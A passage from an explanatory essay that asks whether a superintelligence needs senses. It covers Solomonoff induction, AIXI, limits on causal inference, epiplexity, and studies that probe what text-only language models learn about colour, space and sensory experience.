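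Suppose the sequence is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints 01 four times, then 1s forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536, so the shorter program counts 64 times as much. The learner therefore gives a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%, that the next item is 0. If a 1 arrives instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and the learner uses only the longer one. These lengths are invented, but the second program would normally be longer because it has to specify when the pattern changes.

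Solomonoff proved that this method's prediction error is bounded for any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). Its predictions therefore end up about as good as those of someone who knew the source from the start. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can get closer and closer to M(x), but it cannot calculate how close it is.

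### From predicting to acting

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It then takes the first action of the plan π that maximises this sum:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q), summed over every program q that fits the history so far

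Each program q is a possible world. It fits the history if, given the agent's past actions, it would have produced exactly the observations and rewards the agent received. As before, ℓ(q) is the program's length. A plan π specifies what to do after every possible future observation, and R(π, q) is the total reward π would collect in world q up to a fixed final step. AIXI therefore chooses the plan with the highest average total reward across the worlds that fit the history, giving more weight to simpler worlds, which have shorter programs.

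Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same idea to measure the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

In this formula, π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. An environment μ is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes this rule, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1.

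They justify the extra weight for simple environments with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Their objection is fair, but the measure has to weight environments unequally, because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to 1.

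In Legg and Hutter's theory, the most general formal theory of intelligence, an agent receives only a symbol from a finite list, such as "cold", "warm" or "hot", together with a reward. They call this input a "perception", but the symbol could come from a thermometer or from someone typing. In this sense, the theory already describes a system that works on symbols alone.

### Why no sense is privileged

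Suppose one learner receives a film as a list of pixel values, and another receives the same film as musical notes, converted by a reversible method. Adding the converter to any program that prints the pixel values produces a program that prints the notes. The shortest programs for the two versions therefore differ in length by little more than the length of the converter, or of the reverse converter, however long the film is. If each converter is 1,000 bits long, the shortest program for the notes is at most about 1,000 bits longer than the one for the pixel values, even for a film of a billion bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) restate this standard result in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, along with a similar one for switching from one general-purpose computer to another.

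An ideal learner would therefore learn almost as well from the notes as from the pictures, which supports the claim that a superintelligence does not need human-like senses. But the fixed amount of extra program length can matter a lot when there is little data, since 1,000 extra bits can reduce a program's weight by a factor of 2^1000. The conversion must also keep all the information, so a caption is not a recoding of a photograph. The result also covers only the length of programs, not their running time. An encrypted film is a recoding too, and with a short key it adds very few bits for the ideal learner, but no real computer could learn anything from it.

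Even an ideal learner such as Solomonoff's method needs observations. Before it receives any, it assigns higher probabilities to simpler sequences, and those probabilities would be the same in a universe where ice sinks. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger points to $10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or no?" and hands over the note after each yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes without hesitation. The stranger then shoots the player, as he had planned to do if the thirteenth answer was yes. Legg and Hutter use the example to distinguish intelligence from success, but it also shows a limit of calculation, because the player could not have worked out the plan from the first twelve rounds.

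Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI and the intelligence measure cannot be computed exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure can only be approached in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The theories describe what a machine with unlimited calculation could do with a stream of data, and engineers cannot build such a machine.

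### Does a general agent need a model of the world?

Brooks hoped that a robot could manage with little internal description of the world by looking at the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide range of long goals must contain a world model. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in;
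- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the probabilities of what follows each action never change;
- the agent has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice when given the same goal and history;
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If all of these hold, an outsider can work out how the environment behaves just from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on some pushes and sticks on others. The outsider lets the agent pursue either of two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes or that it opens more often. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. The outsider then repeats the request with 31, 32 and so on. If the agent switches from "more often" to "at most" at around 70, the door probably opens on about 70% of pushes.

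If the true probability is P, the error in this estimate is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). If P is 0.5 and the agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

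Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action are an exception to the theorem and need no model. Brooks's obstacle-avoiding robots came close to being such agents, so their success does not contradict the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's choices contain the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem unrealistically assumes that the agent always knows the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

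The states in the theorem can be symbols, so the theorem does not show that a general agent needs senses. But a model of a particular environment contains facts that are true there and may be false elsewhere, such as how often a door sticks. A chess program can work out all the such facts it needs from the rules of chess. An agent that runs a hospital would need facts about the patients, drugs and staff there, which it could not find by calculation alone.

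### What more of the same data cannot settle

Even a learner with unlimited data may not be able to tell what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1. In the first model, a fair coin sets X, and Y then takes the same value as X nine times in ten. In the second model, a fair coin sets Y, and X takes the same value as Y nine times in ten. Both models give the same probabilities for every combination:

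| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Now someone sets X to 1 by hand. In the first model, Y still copies X nine times in ten, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In the second model, a separate coin toss determines Y regardless of X, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5. If X is a warning light and Y is an overheated engine, the second model is right, because switching on the light does not heat the engine.

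A billion more observations would only make the learner's copy of the table more precise. Preferring the simpler model does not help either, because each model is the other with the letters swapped, so their programs are about equally long. As with Newman's objection, two different arrangements of the world fit all the information the learner has.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, distinguishes three levels of question in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Questions at the first level are about association, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Questions at the second level are about intervention, such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price. Questions at the third level are about counterfactuals, such as whether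 a particular customer would have bought the floss if the price had been lower.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalises the coin example. According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), for any causal model that answers questions about association, another gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about interventions. Knowing the result of every intervention also does not, in general, determine the counterfactuals. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), the theorem holds for "almost all" causal models, which allows for special cases where the lower level determines the higher one.

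*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which the information a learner is missing, even after infinitely many observations, grows with the square of the number of variables. Doubling the number of variables therefore roughly quadruples what the learner must find out by some means other than observation.

A machine with a camera has the same problem if it only watches. The theorem is therefore an argument for experiments, or for assumptions about causes, but not for sight in particular. Experiments don't always need a body either, since a program can show two versions of a web page to different visitors. A machine that reads can also learn from other people's experiments. If a medical journal reports that doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients and more of them recovered, the machine has second-hand evidence about an intervention, which a machine with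 no data from the world would lack.

Missing data can leave a similar gap, as Dominitz and Manski discuss for surveys that some people don't answer. Suppose 60% of people answer and half of those say yes, so 30% of everyone surveyed said yes. The other 40% might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yes answers is between 30% and 70%. Surveying a million more people wouldn't narrow this range if they answered at the same rate. Election polls in the United States often have response rates below 2%, so without further assumptions the range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

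Researchers usually narrow the range by assuming that people who did not answer resemble those who did. Dominitz and Manski think that choosing believable assumptions is a large part of intelligence, and they see no sign that current machine learning will do it better than people. Their doubt about machine learning is a judgement about particular methods and does not follow from their mathematics alone. The range limits people and machines equally, but a superintelligence might outdo people by thinking of another source of data, such as administrative records.

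### How far could a little data go?

A superintelligence might need very little data if it could infer enough from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued for this in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people much cleverer than today's receive a signal from outside their universe, one picture at a time. They have years to think about each picture, and they work out a great deal about the senders from very few pictures.

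Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He meant only that it would be considering the theory, though it might think Newton's more likely. Merely considering a theory is in one sense too easy a test, since Solomonoff's method considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives. The important questions are how much weight the theory would get and whether a real machine could find it.

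His optimism has some basis. Three black-and-white frames from a basic webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 8 bits per pixel, contain over seven million bits, and the basic equations of a physical theory can be written in far fewer. But most of those bits describe things like the apple's skin and the sensor's noise. The frames give only three positions for the fall itself. If the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 pixels in the three frames, it moved 5 pixels and then 15, so its speed increased by 10 pixels per frame. To turn this into a physical acceleration, the machine would need to know the size of the apple and the time between frames.

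Many other laws fit three positions of a falling object. General relativity and Newton's theory, for example, predict falls that differ by roughly one part in a billion, too little for any webcam to detect. The machine would need other evidence to choose between them, such as the slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers measured before Einstein.

The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* replies to Yudkowsky by describing two limits on inference. The first is that the data may not contain the answer. If someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. The second is that an answer the data do contain can take too long to work out. A map determines the shortest route through a set of cities, but finding it by checking every route quickly becomes impossible as the number of cities grows, since even twenty cities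 allow about 60 quadrillion round trips.

The essay's example also shows how much intelligence can help. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter, because they had methods for ruling out vast numbers of routes at once. So a hard limit on one method is weak evidence of a limit on all methods. Even according to the essay, nobody knows the smallest number of steps needed to discover gravity, and it might be quite small.

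Its stronger argument is that a learner skips steps by reusing what it already knows. A machine designed to think of gravity immediately would have that knowledge built in, and someone, or some earlier learning process, would have had to acquire it. This makes it doubtful that a machine could start with no knowledge and understand physics after three frames. The argument doesn't rule out a machine that has read the physics library and then sees the apple, but such a machine already has a great deal of data from the world.

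### Why a reasoner can still learn by deduction

Calculation cannot supply the facts discussed so far, but classical information theory seems to imply the much stronger claim that calculation never supplies any new information. Applying a fixed rule to data cannot increase the information in them as Claude Shannon defined it. The shortest program that outputs the result can be longer than the shortest one that outputs the data, but by at most about the length of the rule.

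The classical measures of information are hard to reconcile with what can be learned by calculation. The number 8,633 already determines that its prime factors are 89 and 97, but most people learn something when they work them out. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, played against itself and ended with megabytes of learned values in its network. A short program could specify the rules and the training method, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

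Finzi and colleagues resolve the conflict by limiting the learner's computing time. Under the classical measures, a reasoner immediately sees every consequence of what it knows, without any computation. A real reasoner has to compute each consequence, so it may not know things that follow from information it already has.

To measure what such a reasoner can learn, they consider every program that predicts the data and runs within a time limit T. They add the length of the program to the number of bits it would still take, on average, to record the data with the program's help. The best program, P*, makes this total as small as possible:

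P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data X, and E is the average over the data that might occur. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, and use it to measure the structure that the learner can extract. The second part, which they call time-bounded entropy, is whatever still looks random to the learner.

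For example, suppose some data take a million bits to record without compression. Using patterns in the data, a 50,000-bit program reduces this to 600,000, for a total of 650,000. A 200,000-bit program reduces it to 500,000, but its total is 700,000, so the shorter program is better. If no other program gives a smaller total within the time limit, the data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules, all of which fit in eight bits:

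| Rule | What the final rows look like | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern | Very little, because it soon predicted everything |
| 30 | Apparently random | Almost nothing, because it could not improve |
| 54 | A mixture of order and disorder | A great deal, and it kept improving with more training |

Some calculations, though not all, can therefore produce data with a lot to learn in them. What there is to learn also depends on the learner. Models that had to predict the final row of rule 54 without writing out the steps in between learned more and more about the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Models that could write out those steps did worse at first, but above a certain amount of computing power they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the short rule and could apply it. They then needed much less stored structure.

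A learner can even acquire methods that the process behind the data never used. The writer of a detective story can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader trying to identify the murderer has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues set up a similar problem by hiding part of the starting row and having a model predict the result. The model had to work out which hidden values were consistent with the part of the result it had already seen, which the program that generated the data never had to do.

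The same approach explains why recoding matters for real machines even though it barely matters for ideal ones. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess records that gave the moves before the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is much harder than working out the final position from the moves. The models given the harder task learned more structure and were later better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

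Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much models could learn from ordinary data, and the estimate was higher for text than for images. In one collection of small pictures, over 99% of the information looked random to the model, mostly because it could not predict the exact value of each pixel. This favours the proposal, since a model with limited computing power may get more structure from text than from an equally long stream of pixels. But the result depends partly on format, since compressing the images into a smaller set of codes before training raised their epiplexity considerably.

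Epiplexity measures how much a model learns, but Finzi and colleagues stress that what it learns may not be useful for any particular task. Even a model that had learned everything about rule 54 would not know whether a warning light heats an engine. Other researchers have begun to test whether training on such computed data helps with language, including Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*.

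A machine with the correct laws of physics could deduce far more about the world, but it would still be limited by computing power. Finzi and colleagues accept that a short program simulating those laws might in principle reproduce natural data, but they expect it to need more computation than any physical machine could perform. The program would also need a starting state, because the laws alone do not determine how many people live in Vitoria or which language they speak at home.

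## What do models trained only on text learn about the perceived world?

A machine without sensors still needs facts about the world, and text is the obvious source. Text-only models have processed billions of sentences about colours, streets and smells without perceiving these things. Several research groups have measured how much the models learned.

Nearly all of this work is confounded by the fact that people with senses wrote the text. The word "orange" appears in similar sentences to "red" partly because the writers had seen both colours. If a text-only model learns how something looks, this shows that a system can do without senses of its own, but the model still depended on the writers' perception.

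### Reading a property off a network's numbers

Researchers could simply ask a model where Cairo is, but it might repeat a sentence from its training text. Probing looks inside the network instead. As a network processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to calculate some property from that list. To probe for latitude, they feed in the names of many cities, collect the lists, and choose the weights w and the constant b that make this sum come closest to the true latitudes:

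latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the network's numbers for a city. Suppose there were only three, and for Cairo they were 0.2, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 10, −20 and 4 and a constant of 6, the probe would give 2 + 20 + 2 + 6 = 30, and Cairo lies about 30 degrees north. The researchers then test the formula on cities they left out when choosing the weights.

If the formula works on those cities, the network's numbers contain easily extracted information about latitude. But a complicated probe can itself learn to work out the property from hints in the numbers, so researchers keep probes simple and check that the probes do much worse on an untrained network or on scrambled labels.

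A good probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. You could infer the weather from a shop's receipts, because people buy umbrellas when it rains, but the till doesn't use the weather to add up the bill. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the network's internal numbers so that the probe gives a different value, then checking whether the output changes to match. If changing the probe's reading for Cairo to 60 degrees north made a model describe snowy winters there, the model was probably using something like latitude. But a large change can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so even this evidence needs care.

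### Colours, compass points, a board and a map

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) tested whether text-only models such as BERT have similar embeddings for words that name similar-looking colours. Abdou and colleagues used data from 51 American English speakers who had named 330 colour chips. They located each chip in CIELAB, a system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. They then compared similarities between the word embeddings with similarities between the colours, and also fitted a linear formula from the embeddings to the colours. Both methods found significant agreement, which was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The study didn't show whether the models used this structure for anything, and the structure presumably got into the text through writers who could see.

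Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models could connect their words to something new. They gave each model small text grids, in which a 1 among 0s marked a position, and labelled each grid with the right word, such as "left". The model then had to label new grids, some of which needed a word missing from the examples, such as "right". They ran similar tests with compass directions, and with colour names paired with the amounts of red, green and blue light that make up each colour. The models had between 124 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest, GPT-3, learned the words in the examples and extended the pattern to several new ones.

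GPT-3 could have memorised colour tables and maps from the web, so Patel and Pavlick rotated their worlds so that, for example, "north" always pointed east. GPT-3 could still learn the words, but it did much worse when they assigned the words at random. It had apparently learned how the directions relate to each other, and those relations are the same whichever way north points. Newman objected that relations alone leave choices like the direction of north open, but in this experiment a few examples were enough to settle it.

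The best-known intervention experiment used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of squares such as "D3, C5". The model was trained only to predict the next move, without being given the board or the rules, and its predictions were almost always legal. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations was wrong about 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

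The researchers then changed the model's internal numbers so that the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. The model's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board, as they should if it was using this internal board. They averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the numbers alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model wasn't relying on memorised positions from its training. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a linear probe works very well if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the model represents the board relative to the player who moves next.

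Othello is also the only case here in which the training data didn't come from people who perceive the world, since a program generated those 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. But a few rules define the game completely, and every transcript contains all the information about its board, while text about cities or flowers is much less complete.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran the names of about 40,000 places around the world through Llama 2, a family of text-only models, and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the places' locations. Probes for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines also worked well, but the probe for locations within New York City did much worse.

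A probe could locate places accurately by combining cruder facts, such as that a place is in France, even if the model had nothing like a map. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without any places from a particular country or region, it located those places much less accurately, though it still tended to put them in roughly the right direction from the others. This suggests that the probe used a mixture of cruder facts and real geography. They also set a single neuron to different values, which shifted the decade the model gave for a well-known song, film or book. All the places and dates came from people who had travelled, measured and kept records.

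### Which text prepares a model to see

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained over a hundred language models on different mixtures of text. They then added vision to each model to find out which text had best prepared it to see.

To add sight, they attached a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images that turns each picture into numbers. They trained a small connecting network on a million captioned pictures, then trained the language model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with pictures. Most of the language models had 3 billion parameters and had trained on 30 billion tokens. Because these models received the same pictures in the same order, differences in their visual ability should have come from the text they had learned from earlier.

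Sixteen of the models had each trained on a single kind of text, such as law, food or computer code. The models that did best on tests of counting, depth and spatial layout had trained either on text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text that describes how things look, such as writing about art and food. Adding more reasoning text kept improving visual performance until it made up about 75% of the training text. A little visual description was also important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

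Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two largely separate visual abilities.

| | Perception | Reasoning about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Example tasks | Recognising objects, reading text and charts | Counting, judging depth, science questions with diagrams |
| Text that helped most | Varied web pages | Code, mathematics, academic writing |
| Effect of a different vision encoder | The pattern changed | The same upward trend with more reasoning text |
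| Effect of removing training pictures that exercise perception | Large drop | Modest drop |

Varied web text helped most with small and medium-sized objects in a picture. Han and colleagues suggest this is because web pages mention many different things, including details that people easily overlook.

The evidence for two separate abilities is fairly thin. Across 105 models, scores on the two kinds of perception test correlated at 0.37 and scores on the two kinds of reasoning test at 0.33, so even tests of the same supposed ability weren't closely related. The effects of changing the training text were also small. Average scores in the search for the best mixture ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers kept the random starting point fixed, so it is hard to tell how much of a half-point difference was chance. But they repeated the comparison with two 7-billion-parameter models,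 each trained on a trillion tokens. The one trained on more reasoning text scored 38.6%, and the one trained on a mixture chosen for language tasks scored 37.3%.

Some of these points didn't require sight. When the researchers added an earlier round of training on picture questions with the pictures removed, the two larger models gained about another point each. They improved most on questions that need background knowledge. For example, a model can often guess that a banana is yellow without looking at it. Both models got worse at reading text in images.

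Han and colleagues also asked models to explain their answers to picture questions, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code with reasoning in the training text rose from 0% to 100%, the explanations became more than six times as long, and the share judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. This is some support for the view that reasoning learned from text transfers to pictures. The researchers consider it strong support, but over 90% of the explanations were still judged unsound.

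The confound applies less to reasoning than to perception. The researchers used a language model to label their text, and it classified about 27% of the web passages but under 4% of the code as describing visible things. So the code, which helped most with reasoning about pictures, contained very few such descriptions. The whole system still depended on real images, since the vision encoder and the later training both used them.

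### How people and models rate words

Another group of studies compares models' ratings of ordinary words with people's. Psychologists have asked thousands of people questions such as how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it, on a scale from 0 to 5. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 4,442 words. Their expanded version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), added Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

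The ratings cover 18 dimensions in three groups:

- Seven are non-sensory: how pleasant, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete, and easy to imagine something is.
- Six are sensory: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five are motor: actions with the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and head.

The models at first replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much humans experience each thing. A model trained on enough text could in principle answer this question about people correctly.

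In the 2023 version, the median correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's was 0.64 on the non-sensory dimensions but 0.35 on the sensory and motor ones. For GPT-4, the medians were 0.77 and 0.57. Both models' ratings of how pleasant words are had correlations above 0.9 with people's. For actions with the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

People also disagree with each other, so a low correlation might only mean that a question is hard to answer consistently. The 2025 version therefore compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

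| Model | Training data | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Results were at human level in 16 of 28 cases for non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 for sensory ones and 2 of 20 for motor ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. They also note that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on dimensions related to sight, although the two models differ in many ways besides GPT-4's training on images.

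Models like GPT-3.5 could also have picked up information from human senses in a second way. After the initial training on text, people rated the models' answers, and further training made the models more likely to give the kinds of answers those people preferred. Xu and colleagues think this made little difference, but only the companies know the details of that training.

### Newer models and "The Grounding Gap"

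Xu and colleagues collected their GPT ratings in 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, based on how much they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Here are some of the correlations with people's ratings. "Sensory" is the average of five dimensions, while "movement" is a single dimension about self-motion.

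| Model | Trained on images? | Sensory | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.58 |

In names such as Llama 3.1 8B, the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Within a family, larger models, including those trained only on text, did far better on the sensory dimensions but not on self-motion. It's unclear how close the best models came to people overall, because the paper gives two figures for the highest score that people's own consistency would allow, 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.76 across all 14 dimensions.

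In the other experiments, the task was to write whatever came to mind for a given word. For "sympathy", a person might write "hug, friends, joy, sun". The researchers had models write four such properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted these into sensory or motor properties ("hug"), inner states ("joy"), social situations ("friends") and verbal associations ("sun"). The researchers then tested whether models and people used each category for the same nouns.

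The models mostly didn't match people in the kinds of properties they gave for words. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, while two groups of people would have had a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer inner states, such as emotions. They gave about as many sensory and motor properties as people did, but often for different words. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

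Language is probably not the main cause of the gap, though it might account for some of it. The people in this experiment had answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with English speakers and 236 abstract words gave a similar result. Errors in the sorting don't explain the gap either, since having a person do the sorting changed the average correlation by only about 0.01. On concrete words the models still reached only 0.29 to 0.53, compared with over 0.9 for people, although Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract words.

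To see whether the missing categories existed inside a model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to examine two versions of Google's Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many of these features are active for a recognisable topic. The researchers wrote riddle-like sentences ending in one of 426 nouns, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active just before the noun's position. They found features whose activity matched people's ratings, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Since the researchers picked the best matches from many candidates, some of this agreement may be luck.

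They then held a feature at a high value while the model listed properties. The sensory feature increased sensory and motor properties by 5.3%, and the social feature increased social ones by 14.7%. So these features affect what the model writes, though often not neatly. For example, one of the sensory features responded mainly to food. Gemma 3 was also trained on images, so these results can't show what training on text alone would have produced.

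### Does the gap come from missing senses?

Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that the models lack senses. This fits their results, in which the models were closest to people on feelings and furthest from them on movement. It also fits GPT-4's improvement on dimensions related to sight.

But Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, scored 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that also takes images, scored only 0.30. This is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways, but a missing sense can't explain why the one that takes images scored lower. The low scores for self-motion are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69, so the scores may depend on how a model interprets the question. The results on Xu and colleagues' five motor dimensions, each tied to a named part of the body, are better evidence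 of a real weakness.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a little extra training could close the gap. Although OpenAI's GPT-4o mini accepts images, before this training its ratings of how visual words are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words on 11 sensory and motor dimensions, then tested it on 1,572 other words. Agreement between the model and people on which pairs of words were similar rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

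The training data didn't contain ratings for the test words, so the model must have worked them out from what it had already learned. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised the score on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's agreement with people about movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from how the model used the rating scale. But the extra training included nearly 26,000 ratings from people reporting on their own senses, so this improvement also depended on human perception.

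All of these tests measure how closely a model resembles people, not how capable it is. If a model associates "justice" with "court" and a person associates it with anger, neither is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than Qwen3 4B, but it resembled people less in the property experiment. Kim and colleagues found that more blind than sighted people correctly said sharks have scales. A test scored against sighted people's answers would have counted this against the blind group.

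I find this second reading more convincing for abstract words, where the gap is largest and has no clear connection to what the models can do. I find it less convincing for movement, because a model that can't tell whether a word involves the torso may also lack facts that a surgeon or sports coach needs, even though the rating itself rarely matters. A rating test can't settle this, since it doesn't involve planning a movement that could fail.

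### What the writers left out

A clean test of the confound would need a large body of text from people who had never had the sense in question, and nobody has one. Han and colleagues came somewhat closer by training models on mixtures with no passages labelled as visual. Those models did worse with pictures than models given a small amount of visual description. But the labels applied to passages of about a thousand tokens, and sighted people had presumably written most of the remaining text, so it would still have contained other traces of sight.

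Models also need a great deal of text to learn about the perceived world. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, whereas a child learns what a flower smells like by smelling one. This inefficiency may not matter much for a machine that can read quickly, as long as the text contains the information.

People leave some facts about the perceived world out of their writing. For example, they write that they walked across a gravel beach, but seldom how they shifted their weight when a stone slipped. A model can infer some unstated facts, such as that barns have no heads. But if many different ways of shifting one's weight fit everything people have written, a model can't learn which one is right from more text of the same kind, and someone would have to go to the beach and measure it.

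## Does adding sight or sound improve other thinking?

A model could get the missing facts about walking on gravel from film of people crossing the beach, or from typed measurements of their feet and the stones. Even if both contained the same facts, the model might learn more from the film, and what it learned might help with problems that have nothing to do with beaches.

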